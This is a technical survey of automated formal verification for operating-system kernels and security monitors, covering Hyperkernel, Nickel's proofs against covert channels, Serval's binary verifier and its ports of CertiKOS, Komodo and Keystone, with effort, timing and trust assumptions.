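To translate an address, the processor starts at the root of the page table, which belongs to the process, and follows four entries, one at each level. If the first entry is writable, it leads to another page that belongs only to that process, and the same holds for the next three. So if an address in process a maps to a writable page, that page belongs only to a, and two processes can't have write access to the same page. The walk always has four steps, so the proof can cover each one without induction.

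The isolation property also requires the page at the end of the walk to be a page frame, Hyperkernel's type for ordinary memory. Otherwise a process could own a page-table page, write to it directly, and give itself access to any memory in the machine without making a system call. The group proved similar properties for readable pages and for the tables that control what memory is accessible to devices.

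This property limits what a process can read and write through its page table. It doesn't stop one process from signalling to another by taking or leaving a free page, which is the leak that Sigurbjarnarson's thesis describes.

### Verification time and effort

Hyperkernel has 7,419 lines of kernel code, 804 lines of state-machine specification, 263 of declarative specification (the crosscutting properties) and 197 of representation invariant. That is about one line of specification or invariant for every six lines of kernel code, while seL4 has about 20 lines of proof for each line of code. The comparison somewhat overstates Hyperkernel's advantage, because its kernel lines include start-up code and other parts without a proof, and Nelson and colleagues give no separate count for the equivalence function. They also had to write a 2,878-line verifier, but they list three later systems that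 extend or reuse it: Nickel; Serval, which uses the same encoding of reference counts; and CertiQ, which verifies a compiler for quantum computers.

On a single core, Z3 takes about 45 minutes to check both theorems, 12 for refinement and 33 for crosscutting. The 263 lines of properties take far longer to check than the C code, probably because they contain the quantifiers. With eight threads on a Core i7-7700K, which the paper counts as eight cores, the full check takes about 15 minutes. Raising the maximum number of pages a hundredfold did not noticeably change these times.

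A solver's heuristics change between versions, so a new version may fail to find a proof that the previous one found quickly. To test this, the group verified Hyperkernel with the first version of Z3's source code from each month since January 2016. None of these versions produced a counterexample. Verification times stayed mostly stable, with occasional spikes that the group attributes to regressions and changed heuristics in Z3. Because the test varied only the solver, it gives little evidence about how changes to the kernel's code would affect the proof.

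The best figure for such changes is the time it takes to add a system call. After writing the C code, a programmer specifies the call in Python, extends the equivalence function if the call uses new data, and adds to the representation invariant if necessary. Nelson and colleagues say this usually takes less than an hour. By comparison, the seL4 team needed up to a person-week to prove a new call that only bundled existing ones.

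The hour is how long one of Hyperkernel's authors needed with the libraries for ownership and reference counts already in place and the declarative specification unchanged. Several researchers had worked for about a year to reach that point. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general recipe for finding interfaces or encodings that a solver can handle. A call that needed a new kind of property could therefore take much longer, and they report no time for such a case.

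### The bugs

Nelson and colleagues reviewed the changes made to xv6 between January 2016 and July 2017 to see which bugs the proof would prevent. xv6's developers fixed ten kernel bugs in that period. Two of them involved locks, which Hyperkernel doesn't need because it runs on one core. The verifier would catch four of the other eight: an incorrect pointer, a missing bounds check, a memory leak and an incorrect I/O privilege. Either the verifier or a check at start-up would catch a fifth, a buffer overflow.

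The remaining three were in exec's code for loading program files. Hyperkernel leaves this job to user-space libraries, where the same mistakes could still happen but wouldn't harm the kernel. The sample is small, and the group judged each bug by hand instead of planting it in Hyperkernel and running the verifier. Leaving out the lock bugs also makes the result look better than it would for a multicore kernel.

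During development, the verifier also found mistakes in the C code, including missing argument checks and incorrect assertions that could have crashed the kernel. The three mistakes that the declarative specification exposed are more instructive because they were in the state-machine specification itself.

One bug concerned the file table. Some system calls treated an entry as free if its reference count was zero, while others checked whether its type had a special value, and the calls didn't always update both fields together. The specification had the same bug, so the code matched it, but checking the property about reference counts revealed the problem.

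The other two bugs involved the IOMMU, the hardware that translates the memory addresses devices use. Each device has an entry that points to its own page table. If the kernel reclaims that page table while the entry still points to it, the device may use stale entries to access memory that now serves another purpose. Both the specification and the code allowed this. The isolation property for devices failed because an address translation could end at a free page. The group found a similar bug in the call that invalidates entries in a table for redirecting interrupts.

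### What the proof takes on trust

Both theorems begin with a kernel that is already in a good state, and neither covers how it gets there. Nelson and colleagues left the start-up code unverified, along with the "glue" code in assembly that saves and restores registers around each handler. A proof of either would have required a formal model of x86 processors, including their virtualization features. The group used four simpler checks to reduce the risk:

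- Just before the first process starts, the kernel runs the representation invariant as ordinary code and halts if it fails.
- If no state at all satisfied the crosscutting properties, the crosscutting theorem would hold trivially. The group constructed an initial state that satisfies them.
- LLVM IR has no stack, so the proof can't rule out a stack overflow. A separate program estimates from the assembly code how much stack the handlers can use and confirms that it fits in the kernel's 4 KiB.
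- The verifier assumes that variables don't overlap in memory. Another program confirms this in the finished kernel image.

The LLVM compiler is only partly in the trusted computing base. The verifier checks the LLVM IR after the front end has translated it from C and the optimizer has run, so an error in either step would show up in the checked code. The back end turns the IR into machine code after that check, so users have to trust it. The guarantee doesn't cover the C source either. If the source contains undefined behavior that the front end resolves harmlessly, the verifier won't detect it, and a different compiler might resolve it differently.

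Users also have to trust Z3, Python, the verifier, the hardware and a handwritten model of the instructions that clear the processor's cache of address translations. They have to trust the specifications and the equivalence function too, which people wrote for the proof. A mistake in the equivalence function is easy to overlook. If it omitted the reference counts, the refinement theorem would hold even with the forgotten increment in dup.

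The group proved a safety property of the scheduler but not fairness, so a process that is ready to run could wait forever without violating the proved properties.

### Heiser's objection

Gernot Heiser (2018) called Hyperkernel a toy on the seL4 mailing list, arguing that its approach can't scale beyond toys because it requires a finite interface. He said the approach would fail even on seL4, despite seL4's simplicity. Nelson and colleagues had already conceded in their paper that it wouldn't work on seL4, because seL4's call for revoking capabilities isn't finite. They say verifying such an interface takes a more expressive logic and is difficult with an SMT solver.

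The test with a hundred times as many pages shows that the size of the kernel's tables hardly affects verification time. It doesn't address Heiser's objection, which concerns operations that have to do an unlimited amount of work. Calling the system a "toy" is a little harsh, since Hyperkernel ran a web server that hosted the paper's own Git repository, and its incomplete Linux emulator could run gzip and even Z3. Still, it has no threads and uses only one core, so it is far from a kernel that people could adopt.

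Better evidence comes from systems that other groups designed without push-button verification in mind. *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation* (Nelson, 2025) examines two of them: CertiKOS, whose developers verified it interactively in Coq, and Komodo, whose developers used Dafny. Both are security monitors, small privileged programs that only enforce isolation, and both already had finite interfaces. So although researchers sometimes make an interface finite to get a proof through, a finite interface can also be a natural fit for a program that does very little. Nelson's group did change parts of both interfaces to verify them automatically, and Nelson describes the loss of generality as a tradeoff for automation.

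Heiser's own group later used push-button proofs for code that runs on top of seL4. *First steps in verifying the seL4 Core Platform* (Paturel, Subasinghe and Heiser, 2023) reports an automated correctness proof for the library of a framework, now named Microkit, that makes seL4 easier to build on. A fuller account, *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis, Heiser and colleagues, 2024), explains that interactive proofs take a great deal of labor and expertise, and that people must redo them by hand whenever the code changes. It cites as precedents Hyperkernel and the seL4 project's own use of solvers in 2013 to verify the kernel's compiled binary.

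This is all consistent with what Heiser wrote in 2018. The Microkit library has about 300 lines of C, and Weibel and colleagues chose automation because the code was simple enough for it. The functional correctness proof of seL4 itself is still interactive. But the method now works on a wider range of useful code, including small monitors and libraries as well as teaching systems.

Weibel and colleagues also criticize earlier push-button projects for assuming there is no concurrency, which they say drastically limits what the proofs guarantee. Hyperkernel does rely on this assumption, using one core and keeping interrupts off inside the kernel. But Weibel and colleagues note that seL4's proof also assumes kernel code runs sequentially. The criticism applies more strongly to code outside the kernel, such as the Microkit library, which the kernel can interrupt at any moment.

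## Nickel adds automatic proofs against information leaks, 2018

Hyperkernel's isolation theorem covers memory, but information can also pass between processes through system calls. Whether a call succeeds and what it returns can depend on what another process has done. Two programs that aren't allowed to communicate can use this dependence as a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not intended for communication. A program can also leak a secret this way by accident.

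*Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) is a framework for proving that a kernel's interface has no such channels. The paper begins with common examples of them. On a machine with N pages, one process can take N − 1 of them and then send one bit by taking or leaving the last, which a second process reads by asking for a page. A call that looks up a page can leak the same bit if it returns different errors for a free page and one in use by another process. If the scheduler divides time equally among processes, a process can also send a signal by creating many children, which slows the other processes noticeably.

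A refinement proof doesn't close this channel. If the specification gives the call two different errors, correct code returns them too, so the interface has to change.

### The process-number leak

CertiKOS, the monitor verified in Coq, leaked information through process numbers in two successive versions. At first, a new process got the lowest unused number. Suppose Alice's process creates a child that gets number 5, lets other processes run, then creates another child that gets 9. Alice now knows that the other processes created three processes in between, and they could have chosen how many to create as a way to send her a message.

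Costanzo, Shao and Gu (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs*, closed this channel by giving each process its own range of numbers. If a process may have at most m children, process i with c children so far numbers the next one as follows:

```
child = i × m + c + 1
```

With m = 3, process 1 can create only processes 4, 5 and 6, and process 2 only 7, 8 and 9, so neither gets information about the other. But process 6's own number reveals that its parent already had two children. The Coq proof allowed this because its definition of security doesn't restrict what a parent passes to a new child during the call.

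Nelson and colleagues found the second leak in 2019, when they ported CertiKOS for automatic verification and checked it against Nickel's conditions. They changed the call so that the caller chooses the child's number, and the call fails if that number is outside the caller's range. The ranges are fixed and public, so a failure reveals nothing about other processes. A parent can still disclose how many children it has by numbering them in order, but the kernel no longer does this automatically.

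Letting the caller choose fixes the leak in CertiKOS only because each caller has a separate range. Hyperkernel's processes also choose their own pages, but from one shared pool, so its page allocation leaks information.

### From whole runs to single steps

A programmer who uses Nickel first writes a policy that divides the system into domains, such as one for each process and one for the scheduler, and lists which domains may influence which others. The notation d ↝ u means that domain d may influence domain u, and dom(a, s) is the domain that performs action a in state s. For a system call, this is usually the running process.

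Noninterference requires every action a to return the same output when a run is replayed without some or all of the earlier actions that the policy doesn't allow to influence a, either directly or through other domains. This must hold for every run of the system. Sequential process numbers violate this requirement. If one process creates process 3, another creates process 4 and the first then creates process 5, removing the second creator's action changes the last number from 5 to 4.

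Runs can have any length, so a solver can't check them all. Nickel instead checks seven "unwinding conditions" on single actions, generalized from those of the computer scientist John Rushby. The programmer supplies an invariant I and, for each domain u, a relation s ≈[u] t, meaning that states s and t look the same to u. In the table, d stands for dom(a, s), and the conditions after the first two apply to states that satisfy I.

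| Condition | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | I(init), and I(s) ⇒ I(step(s, a)) | The system starts in a good state, and every action keeps it in one. |
| Equivalence | ≈[u] is reflexive, symmetric and transitive | "Looks the same" behaves like equality. |
| Same actor | s ≈[d] t ⇒ dom(a, t) = d | If two states look the same to the domain that acts in one, that domain also acts in the other. |
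| Same permission | s ≈[u] t ⇒ (dom(a, s) ↝ u ⇔ dom(a, t) ↝ u) | If two states look the same to u, they agree on whether the action may influence u. |
| Output consistency | s ≈[d] t ⇒ output(s, a) = output(t, a) | A call's result depends only on what the caller can observe. |
| Local respect | not (d ↝ u) ⇒ s ≈[u] step(s, a) | An action that may not influence u changes nothing that u can observe. |
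| Weak step consistency | s ≈[u] t and s ≈[d] t ⇒ step(s, a) ≈[u] step(t, a) | What u observes after an action depends only on what u and the actor could observe before it. |

Sequential numbering breaks at least one of these conditions whichever relation the programmer chooses. The kernel keeps a counter for the next number, and another process's call raises it from 4 to 5. If Alice can observe the counter, the call changes something she observes, so local respect fails. If she can't, the states before and after the call look the same to her, but creating a process returns 4 before the call and 5 after it, so output consistency fails.

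The conditions are enough because the full run and the shortened run keep looking the same to the observer and to everyone who can still influence the observer. Local respect ensures this at each deleted action, and weak step consistency ensures it at each remaining action. Output consistency then gives equal outputs at the end. This argument is an induction over runs of any length, which solvers are bad at, so the group proved it once in Coq for every system. Z3 then has to check only the conditions for each new kernel.

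Users have to trust the policy, which is short, but not the invariant or the relations. Any invariant and relations that satisfy the conditions establish noninterference, and a bad choice only makes the proof fail.

Nickel needs another restriction to extend the result from the specification to the code. The specification must be deterministic, and the code must return exactly the same outputs, because the code could leak information through any choice the specification left open. For example, the specification can't let the kernel allocate just any free page. The designer must let the caller choose the page, write the allocation algorithm into the specification, or hide physical pages behind virtual addresses.

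Automation also ruled out the common defence of encrypting process numbers so that nobody can predict them. This leaks a negligible amount in practice, but proving that would require reasoning about probabilities.

### NiStar, NiKOS and an avionics interface

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues applied Nickel to two kernels and one specification without code. One author did the specification and proof of each.

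| | NiStar | NiKOS | ARINC 653 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operations | 46 | 7 | 14 |
| Lines of policy | 26 | 14 | 33 |
| Lines of interface specification | 714 | 82 | 240 |
| Lines of invariants and relations | 716 | 156 | 146 |
| Lines of kernel code | 3,155 | 343 | none |
| Specification and proof effort | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Verification time, four cores | 72 minutes | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |

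The code counts leave out 4,829 lines of start-up and library code that the two kernels share. Including them, as Hyperkernel's count does, gives NiStar about one line of specification and proof input for every five and a half lines of code, close to Hyperkernel's one for every six. So the stronger property did not make the proof much longer. The six weeks don't include the roughly six months several researchers spent implementing NiStar, or the two months the group spent trying out definitions of noninterference. The slowest part of the proof work was deciding what each domain can observe.

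NiStar is the most ambitious of the three because its users can set their own policies. Every object carries labels. For example, a user can label some files as secret and let an untrusted spellchecker read them. The spellchecker then can't send anything to the network, and its output can reach the screen only through a terminal program that the user has authorized to release the data.

NiStar's design follows an earlier research kernel, HiStar, but closes several of its channels. In HiStar, a thread could delete an object without having permission to write to it. Another thread that could read the object would see whether it still existed, and so learn one bit. NiStar requires write permission for deletion, but this means some objects may become impossible to delete.

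NiStar's scheduler goes through a fixed list of time slots, each of which names a thread, and labels determine who may fill a slot. To compare it with a round-robin scheduler, which gives every thread a turn, the group had one process measure the gaps between its turns while another repeatedly created and killed 30 child processes. The gaps varied under round-robin but stayed constant under NiStar's scheduler. Nickel also rejected the round-robin version and produced a counterexample. The group then added each channel from its survey to NiStar's specification, and Nickel found them all.

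NiKOS copies the interface of CertiKOS, so the effort behind the two can be roughly compared. Costanzo and colleagues wrote about 4,100 lines of Coq for their security proof, not counting their reusable framework. NiKOS needed 252 lines of policy, specification and proof input, which also cover the correctness of the code. But the Coq proof extends to the assembly code, while Nickel, like Hyperkernel, verifies LLVM IR and does not verify the start-up and glue code.

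The group also had to change how NiKOS starts programs. CertiKOS loaded the program file while creating a process, which used up some of the process's memory quota, but the CertiKOS specification treated loading as having no effect. NiKOS creates an empty process and loads each page when the process first needs it.

ARINC 653 is a standard for aircraft operating systems, which run programs in separate partitions. *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2015) used Isabelle to find leaks in the standard and confirmed them in two open-source kernels. Tested on these known flaws, Nickel found the same three causes: missing permission checks, identifiers drawn from a shared pool, and error codes that reveal too much. The proof succeeded once Nickel's developers fixed them. A follow-up by Zhao's group, *Refinement-based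 Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017), had already reported four new covert channels.

A proof can also succeed because the policy is too loose. *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from the group's own work. Their ARINC 653 policy treats the component that forwards messages as a single domain, so it can't catch a leak that mixes data from different ports. The NiKOS policy lets information flow from every process to the scheduler and back, so two processes might communicate through the scheduler without violating the policy. The group built a second version, NiKOS+, whose policy forbids any flow to the scheduler.

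### CertiKOS and Komodo without unbounded actions

The original CertiKOS proof compares what a process observes before and after a "big step". When a process gives up the processor, the big step includes everything the other processes do until it runs again. Costanzo and colleagues had to treat the whole wait as one step because registers belong to whichever process is running. In two states that look the same to a waiting process, the system may be about to execute different instructions, and only one of them might return control to that process.

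But a wait can contain any number of actions, and the logic of Serval, the framework for the 2019 ports, can't express that. Costanzo and colleagues had already split their proof into three properties of single actions, so Nelson and colleagues proved those for the port. For a process p, they are:

```
p acts:                 s ≈[p] t   ⇒   step(s, a) ≈[p] step(t, a)
another process acts:                  s ≈[p] step(s, a)
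p gets control back:    s ≈[p] t   ⇒   step(s, a) ≈[p] step(t, a)
```

In words, the result of p's action depends only on what p can observe, other processes change nothing p can observe, and when p resumes, it finds only what it could have expected. Together these properties imply the big-step guarantee by induction, a step the solver does not prove. Nelson and colleagues also proved Nickel's conditions for the port.

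Komodo protects enclaves, programs whose memory even the operating system is not allowed to read. Its proof uses big steps, which begin and end in the operating system and can include any amount of enclave execution. The proof had no ready-made properties for single steps, so Nelson and colleagues proved only Nickel's conditions for that port, then compared the old and new definitions on examples.

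| Behaviour | Original noninterference definition | Definition for the port |
|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS: a process learns about another existing process | forbids | forbids |
| CertiKOS: a new child learns how many children its parent has | allows | forbids |
| Komodo: the operating system learns the contents of a finished enclave | forbids | forbids |
| Komodo: a monitor call overwrites an enclave's memory with zeros | allows | forbids |

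The definitions give different results for the zeros because they make different comparisons. Komodo's definition compares two runs, which look the same if both end with zeros. Local respect compares the enclave's memory before and after the call, and that memory has changed. The original Komodo was still safe from this bug because its functional specification rules out such a call.

The port's definition therefore isn't simply a weaker version of the original, but it isn't clearly stronger either, since Nelson and colleagues say Komodo's definition may exclude bugs that theirs allows. They have no general method for comparing the two.

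### Clocks, caches and other cores

Nickel's proofs cover only what the specification describes. NiStar's scheduler hides how many time slots other threads use, but the proof doesn't cover how long an operation takes on a real clock. The CertiKOS proof has a similar gap because its processor model omits the x86 instruction that reads the cycle counter, which a process could use to estimate how long others have run. Costanzo and colleagues suggest making the instruction trap into the kernel.

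Caches are harder to deal with, because a program can time its own memory accesses to learn what another program has left in a shared cache. Neither Nickel nor Serval can prove that such leaks are absent, and Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues think that eliminating them will require new hardware.

Nickel also assumes a single core and handlers that run without interruption. On several cores, another program may observe the state partway through a handler, and the single-step conditions don't cover these intermediate states. Research on this problem continues, for example in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025).

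## Serval verifies the compiled binary, 2019

The verifiers behind Hyperkernel and Nickel check LLVM IR, so their proofs don't cover assembly code. This gap is serious for a security monitor, which needs assembly to save one program's registers and load another's. The University of Washington group spent a year trying to extend its verifiers to monitors, then started over with Serval, a framework for writing verifiers.

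Nelson and colleagues designed Serval to solve three problems. The older verifiers were hard to reuse because they consisted of about 3,000 lines of Python that turned LLVM instructions directly into solver formulas. Symbolic evaluation could also produce so many paths that a proof never finished, and finding the code responsible took expertise. Finally, it was unclear whether the method would work for systems not designed with a solver in mind.

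### An interpreter that becomes a verifier

To build a verifier with Serval, a developer writes an interpreter, a program that carries out machine instructions one at a time. The interpreter stores the values of the processor's registers and the program counter, which holds the position of the next instruction. At each step, it fetches that instruction and updates the stored values.

The developer writes the interpreter in Rosette, an extension of the Racket programming language. Rosette programs can run on ordinary numbers or on unknowns. When X is unknown, Rosette keeps X + 1 as an expression instead of computing it. So if the interpreter runs machine code with unknowns in the registers, each register ends up holding an expression for its final value in terms of the initial ones. This is called symbolic evaluation, and it saves the developer from writing a separate translation from instructions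 to formulas.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a toy instruction set that has five instructions and two registers, a0 and a1. The following program replaces the number in a0 with its sign (1, 0 or −1) and uses a1 as scratch space:

```
0:  sltz a1, a0     a1 = 1 if a0 < 0, otherwise 0
1:  bnez a1, 4      if a1 is not 0, go to line 4
2:  sgtz a0, a0     a0 = 1 if a0 > 0, otherwise 0
3:  ret             stop
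4:  li   a0, -1     a0 = −1
5:  ret             stop
```

With 42 in a0, line 0 sets a1 to 0, line 1 doesn't jump, and line 2 sets a0 to 1. If a0 instead holds an unknown value X, line 0 can produce two states, one with a1 = 1 and one with a1 = 0.

An evaluator can treat such a branch in two ways, which Bornholt and Torlak compare in *Finding Code That Explodes under Symbolic Evaluation* (2018). It can follow each path separately, which keeps many values concrete, but n branches in a row can then produce 2ⁿ paths. Or it can merge the states wherever the paths meet again. The size of the formula then stays polynomial in the size of the program, but more values become symbolic, which can make the formula harder to solve. Rosette combines the two methods. After line 0 it merges the states, with if(c, u, v) standing for "u if c is true, otherwise v":

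```
a1 = if(X < 0, 1, 0)
```

This merge is useful because the evaluator has one state to continue from instead of two. The merge after line 1 is harmful, because there the two states differ in their program counters:

```
program counter = if(X < 0, 4, 2)
```

The interpreter now has to fetch an instruction from an unknown position. Only lines 2 and 4 are possible, but the lookup considers the whole program and returns a merged instruction that stands for all of its lines. The interpreter therefore has to execute every instruction in the program at every step. It is supposed to stop when it reaches `ret`, but because the merged instruction may or may not be `ret`, the interpreter may keep calling itself forever, even though the program has only six lines and no loops.

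Serval's remedy is an operation named split-pc, which the developer adds to the interpreter in one line. It splits the merged state again, so that the program counter is an ordinary number in each part:

| | If X < 0 | If X ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter | 4 | 2 |
| Effect of that line | a0 = −1 | a0 = if(X > 0, 1, 0) |
| Next line | 5, which stops | 3, which stops |

Rosette merges the two results once both paths have stopped, which gives the definition of the sign function:

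```
a0 = if(X < 0, −1, if(X > 0, 1, 0))
```

The operation splits only on the program counter and leaves the other registers merged. Nelson and colleagues applied it before every instruction fetch, which was enough for all the systems they verified. If the program counter could have any value, the operation doesn't help and the evaluation never finishes. That usually indicates a security bug, such as a jump to an unchecked address from an untrusted program.

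The solver can now compare the formula for a0 with a specification. UNSAT's *Serval SOSP'19 Artifact*, the group's guide to repeating its experiments, suggests changing the −1 in line 4 to −2. The verifier then prints a counterexample that starts with −1 in a0 and ends with −2, where the specification requires −1. The check takes about a second. The example specification also fixes the final value of a1, although that register is only scratch space. If a developer left a1 unspecified, a later version of the program could use it differently without breaking the proof.

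The verifiers for real instruction sets are short too. The LLVM verifier has 789 lines and handles the same part of LLVM as Hyperkernel's verifier. The verifier for RISC-V, an open instruction set for processors, has 1,036 lines. They share a framework of 1,244 lines.

### Finding the code that explodes

The cause of an explosion is harder to see in a large verifier than in the sign program. Programmers usually look for slow code with a profiler, which measures how long each function takes, but Bornholt and Torlak show how this can mislead. Their example starts with a list of N unknown integers, keeps the even ones, takes the first few of those and asserts that their sum is even. With N = 20, taking the first few uses about ten times as much time as keeping the even ones, so an ordinary profiler identifies it as the slow step.

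The slowdown comes from the step that picks out the even numbers. Each of the 20 numbers may or may not be even, so this step creates about a million paths, and the next step runs once for each of them. Taking the first few numbers before checking that they are even fixes the problem. Bornholt and Torlak's profiler, SymPro, identifies this step because it tracks how many symbolic values each function creates and how often paths split and merge. They tried it on 15 published tools and found eight previously unknown bottlenecks. Fixing these made some tools up to 290 times faster.

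When Nelson and colleagues ran this profiler on the toy verifier without split-pc, the two highest-ranked functions were the one that executes instructions, as expected, and the one that fetches an instruction from the program. Fetching is a simple lookup that should take almost no work, so its high rank, along with a large number of merges, suggested that the program counter had become symbolic.

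A person still had to draw that conclusion and devise the fix. *Fixing Code That Explodes Under Symbolic Evaluation* (2020) describes SymFix, a tool that automates part of this work by searching for an equivalent program that is faster to evaluate. It sped up 12 of 18 tools, by factors between 1.1 and 91.7, and four of its repairs were as good as experts' or better. According to Nelson, Serval was one of the test cases. Neither tool helps when symbolic evaluation succeeds but the solver gets stuck, for example on formulas that multiply unknowns together.

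### Addresses, system registers and trap handlers

Verifying the monitors took several more optimizations like split-pc. Each supplies a fact that is obvious to someone who knows the system but hard for Rosette and the solver to infer.

One problem is that compiled code refers to memory by number. Suppose a monitor keeps an array of process records, each 24 bytes long, with the process's status 8 bytes into the record. The C expression `procs[pid].status` names the field, but the machine code only computes an address. To find out which field the address belongs to, the verifier computes its offset within a record:

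```
offset = (24 × pid + 8) mod 24
```

Rosette can't simplify (24 × pid + 8) mod 24 to 8, because machine arithmetic can overflow. With 8-bit numbers and pid = 11, the sum is 272, which wraps around to 16, and 16 mod 24 is 16. The verifier therefore has to allow for every field in the record, and the size of the constraints grows with the square of the number of fields.

Serval replaces the expression with 8 but makes the solver prove that the two are equal on that path. In the 8-bit example, they are equal if the code has already checked that pid is at most 10. If they could differ, verification fails, so an incorrect replacement can't lead to a false proof. Hyperkernel's verifier avoided some of these difficulties by forbidding code that turns integers into pointers, but Serval can't enforce that rule on machine code, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

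Serval reads the C types from the binary's debugging information and represents memory as records, arrays and integers of those types. Representing memory as one long array of bytes would also be correct, but would usually produce many more constraints. Serval checks that the typed memory blocks are aligned and don't overlap, so the tool that extracts the debugging information doesn't have to be trusted.

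System registers configure the processor. For example, one holds the address where trap handling begins, and others determine which memory a program may use. A proof about a trap handler starts from an unknown state, and if the values of these registers are unknown too, the verifier explores many paths that can't occur. In practice, the start-up code sets many of these registers once and nothing changes them later. The representation invariant specifies their values, so Serval substitutes those values for the unknowns. This adds no assumption, because the refinement proof must show that every handler preserves the invariant.

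The last problem arises at the start of every trap. The monitor reads the cause of the trap, such as a system-call number, and jumps to the matching handler. If the number is unknown, evaluation produces a single huge formula that contains every handler. Serval asks the developer for a list of the possible numbers and uses it to rewrite the unknown x:

```
x   becomes   if(x = 0, 0, if(x = 1, 1, if(x = 2, 2, ... x)))
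```

The rewritten expression always equals x, but each branch now contains an ordinary number, so the solver can consider one handler at a time. The final x covers any number missing from the list, so a developer who forgets a system call slows the proof but doesn't make it unsound.

### What the proof no longer has to trust

Serval's RISC-V verifier works on the compiled binary that the processor runs. It first uses objdump, a standard tool, to decode the binary into instructions. Because objdump might make a mistake, the verifier re-encodes each instruction and checks that the result matches the original bytes. This check relies on the encoder being correct, but an encoder is generally simpler than a decoder and easier to review.

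The verifier evaluates a trap handler from the address where the processor would start executing it, with arbitrary values in the general registers, to the instruction that returns to the program. It evaluates start-up code the same way, starting from the processor's state after a reset. The proof therefore covers the start-up and register-saving code that Hyperkernel's proof left out.

Verifying the binary also takes the compiler, assembler and linker out of the trusted computing base. If gcc mistranslates a handler, the instructions don't match the specification and the proof fails. Developers can therefore write ordinary C and assembly and let gcc optimize the C.

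The developers of the two monitors that the group ported had less freedom when they wrote the original versions. CertiKOS's developers deleted the C source and kept its Coq translation, which the verified compiler CompCert turned into assembly. They still had to trust the assembler and linker. Komodo's developers wrote their monitor in a structured form of assembly and assigned the registers by hand. They kept most procedures to ten instructions or fewer so that Dafny could verify them in an acceptable time.

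Serval's users still have to trust the solver, Rosette, Serval's own libraries, the specifications, the hardware and the interpreter, which defines what each instruction means. If the interpreter defines an instruction wrongly, the proof is about a processor that behaves differently from the real one. The interpreter can also run real programs, so the Serval team could test it with the standard test suite for RISC-V processors. When the team ran its tests on other tools, it found two bugs in QEMU, a widely used emulator, and one in a formal specification of RISC-V from the Sail project.

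### Porting CertiKOS and Komodo

To test whether existing systems could be verified this way, the group ported CertiKOS from x86 and Komodo from ARM to a RISC-V development board. Both monitors run in the processor's most privileged mode, so there is no lower layer of software to trust. The processor lets a monitor define up to eight regions of physical memory and set what other code may do in each.

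The original CertiKOS monitor isolated processes with page tables. The port instead gives each process one contiguous memory region as large as its quota, and the process manages its own page table inside it. This made it easier to move program loading out of the monitor, and it did not reduce flexibility because CertiKOS never takes memory back from a process.

The Komodo port keeps all enclaves in one region, which the operating system can't access. Page tables separate the enclaves, and the monitor controls how these tables are built. The group changed the calls that map memory so that the caller specifies a page-table page and an entry in it, as in Hyperkernel. The monitor therefore doesn't have to walk through RISC-V's three levels of tables. The group also replaced pointers in the monitor's data with array indices. Verification didn't require this change, but it shortened the representation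 invariant by removing the condition that every pointer is properly aligned.

The Komodo port has fewer features than the verified original because the group started from an earlier, unverified C prototype, which was easier to understand and reuse. The prototype lacks remote attestation, by which an enclave proves to a distant party what code it is running, and it can't change an enclave's memory while the enclave runs.

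For each monitor, the group first compiled the C trap handlers to LLVM IR and proved them against a specification, because errors are easier to track down in that form. It then extended the specification to cover the whole binary, and finally proved safety properties of the specification, including noninterference. Nelson and colleagues report these sizes and times, measured on a Core i7-7700K:

| | CertiKOS port | Komodo port |
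|---|---:|---:|
| Lines of C and assembly | 1,988 | 2,310 |
| Lines relating code to specification, and invariant | 438 | 439 |
| Lines of functional specification | 124 | 445 |
| Lines of safety properties | 297 | 578 |
| Refinement proof, unoptimized binary | 92 s | 275 s |
| Refinement proof, gcc level 1 | 138 s | 309 s |
| Refinement proof, gcc level 2 | 133 s | 289 s |
| Safety proof | 33 s | 477 s |

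The CertiKOS port has one line of specification and proof input for every 2.3 lines of code, the Komodo port one for every 1.6, and Hyperkernel one for every six. Part of the difference may come from how the lines were counted, since Serval's figures include the lines that relate the code's data to the specification's, and Hyperkernel's may not. The original CertiKOS has roughly 200,000 lines of specification and proof in Coq, compared with 859 for the port. That comparison somewhat overstates Serval's advantage, because the Coq proof includes arguments that Serval can't express, such as the induction from single steps to runs of any length.

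These times are approximate. In a sample run in UNSAT's guide, on the same model of processor, the refinement proofs took 127 to 161 seconds for CertiKOS and 351 to 415 seconds for Komodo. A developer can still check a new binary in minutes.

Each port, including its proof, took roughly four person-weeks. This was short for a verified monitor, but the group could reuse the existing designs, code and specifications, and someone else had already worked out which properties were worth proving. The figure also doesn't seem to include developing Serval as a whole or the year spent on the approach that failed. It is therefore a better guide to the time needed to move a small, well-understood system to a finished tool than to the time needed to verify a new one.

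With the optimizations switched off, neither monitor's refinement proof finished within two hours, whichever gcc setting was used to compile the binary. Switching off split-pc alone makes most verification tasks time out, according to UNSAT. The safety proofs were unaffected because they involve only the specifications.

The optimizations that the group developed for CertiKOS were also enough to verify Komodo, which is some evidence that they carry over to new systems. But Komodo's proof took five times as long when gcc optimized the code, even though the source was the same. One author found the cause and wrote another optimization in less than a day, which brought the time close to that for unoptimized code. So an ordinary change, such as a new compiler setting, can make a proof much slower without making it wrong. The group didn't test how long the repair would take someone who hadn't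 helped to build Serval.

### Keystone and the processor

The group also tried Serval on Keystone, an open-source monitor for enclaves on RISC-V. It was still under development and had no formal specification. Keystone gives each enclave a separate memory region instead of isolating enclaves with page tables, so the processor's eight region entries limit how many enclaves Keystone can run. On this board the limit is four, or two if the regions can start and end anywhere (Nelson and Wang, *Developing security monitors on RISC-V*, 2019).

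Nelson and colleagues wrote a specification based on their own understanding of Keystone's design and proved safety properties about it, a check that takes about three seconds. They then compared the specification with the code by hand and found two differences:

- Keystone let an enclave create further enclaves. This broke the property that one enclave must not influence the state of another.
- Keystone required the operating system to create a page table for each enclave, and the monitor checked that the table was well formed. The proof showed that the memory regions were enough for isolation, so the check was unnecessary.

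Keystone's developers accepted both suggestions, forbidding nested enclaves and removing the check. Removing the check made the monitor simpler, which is unusual for a verification project. A proof about the design supported the removal, which would have been risky on intuition alone.

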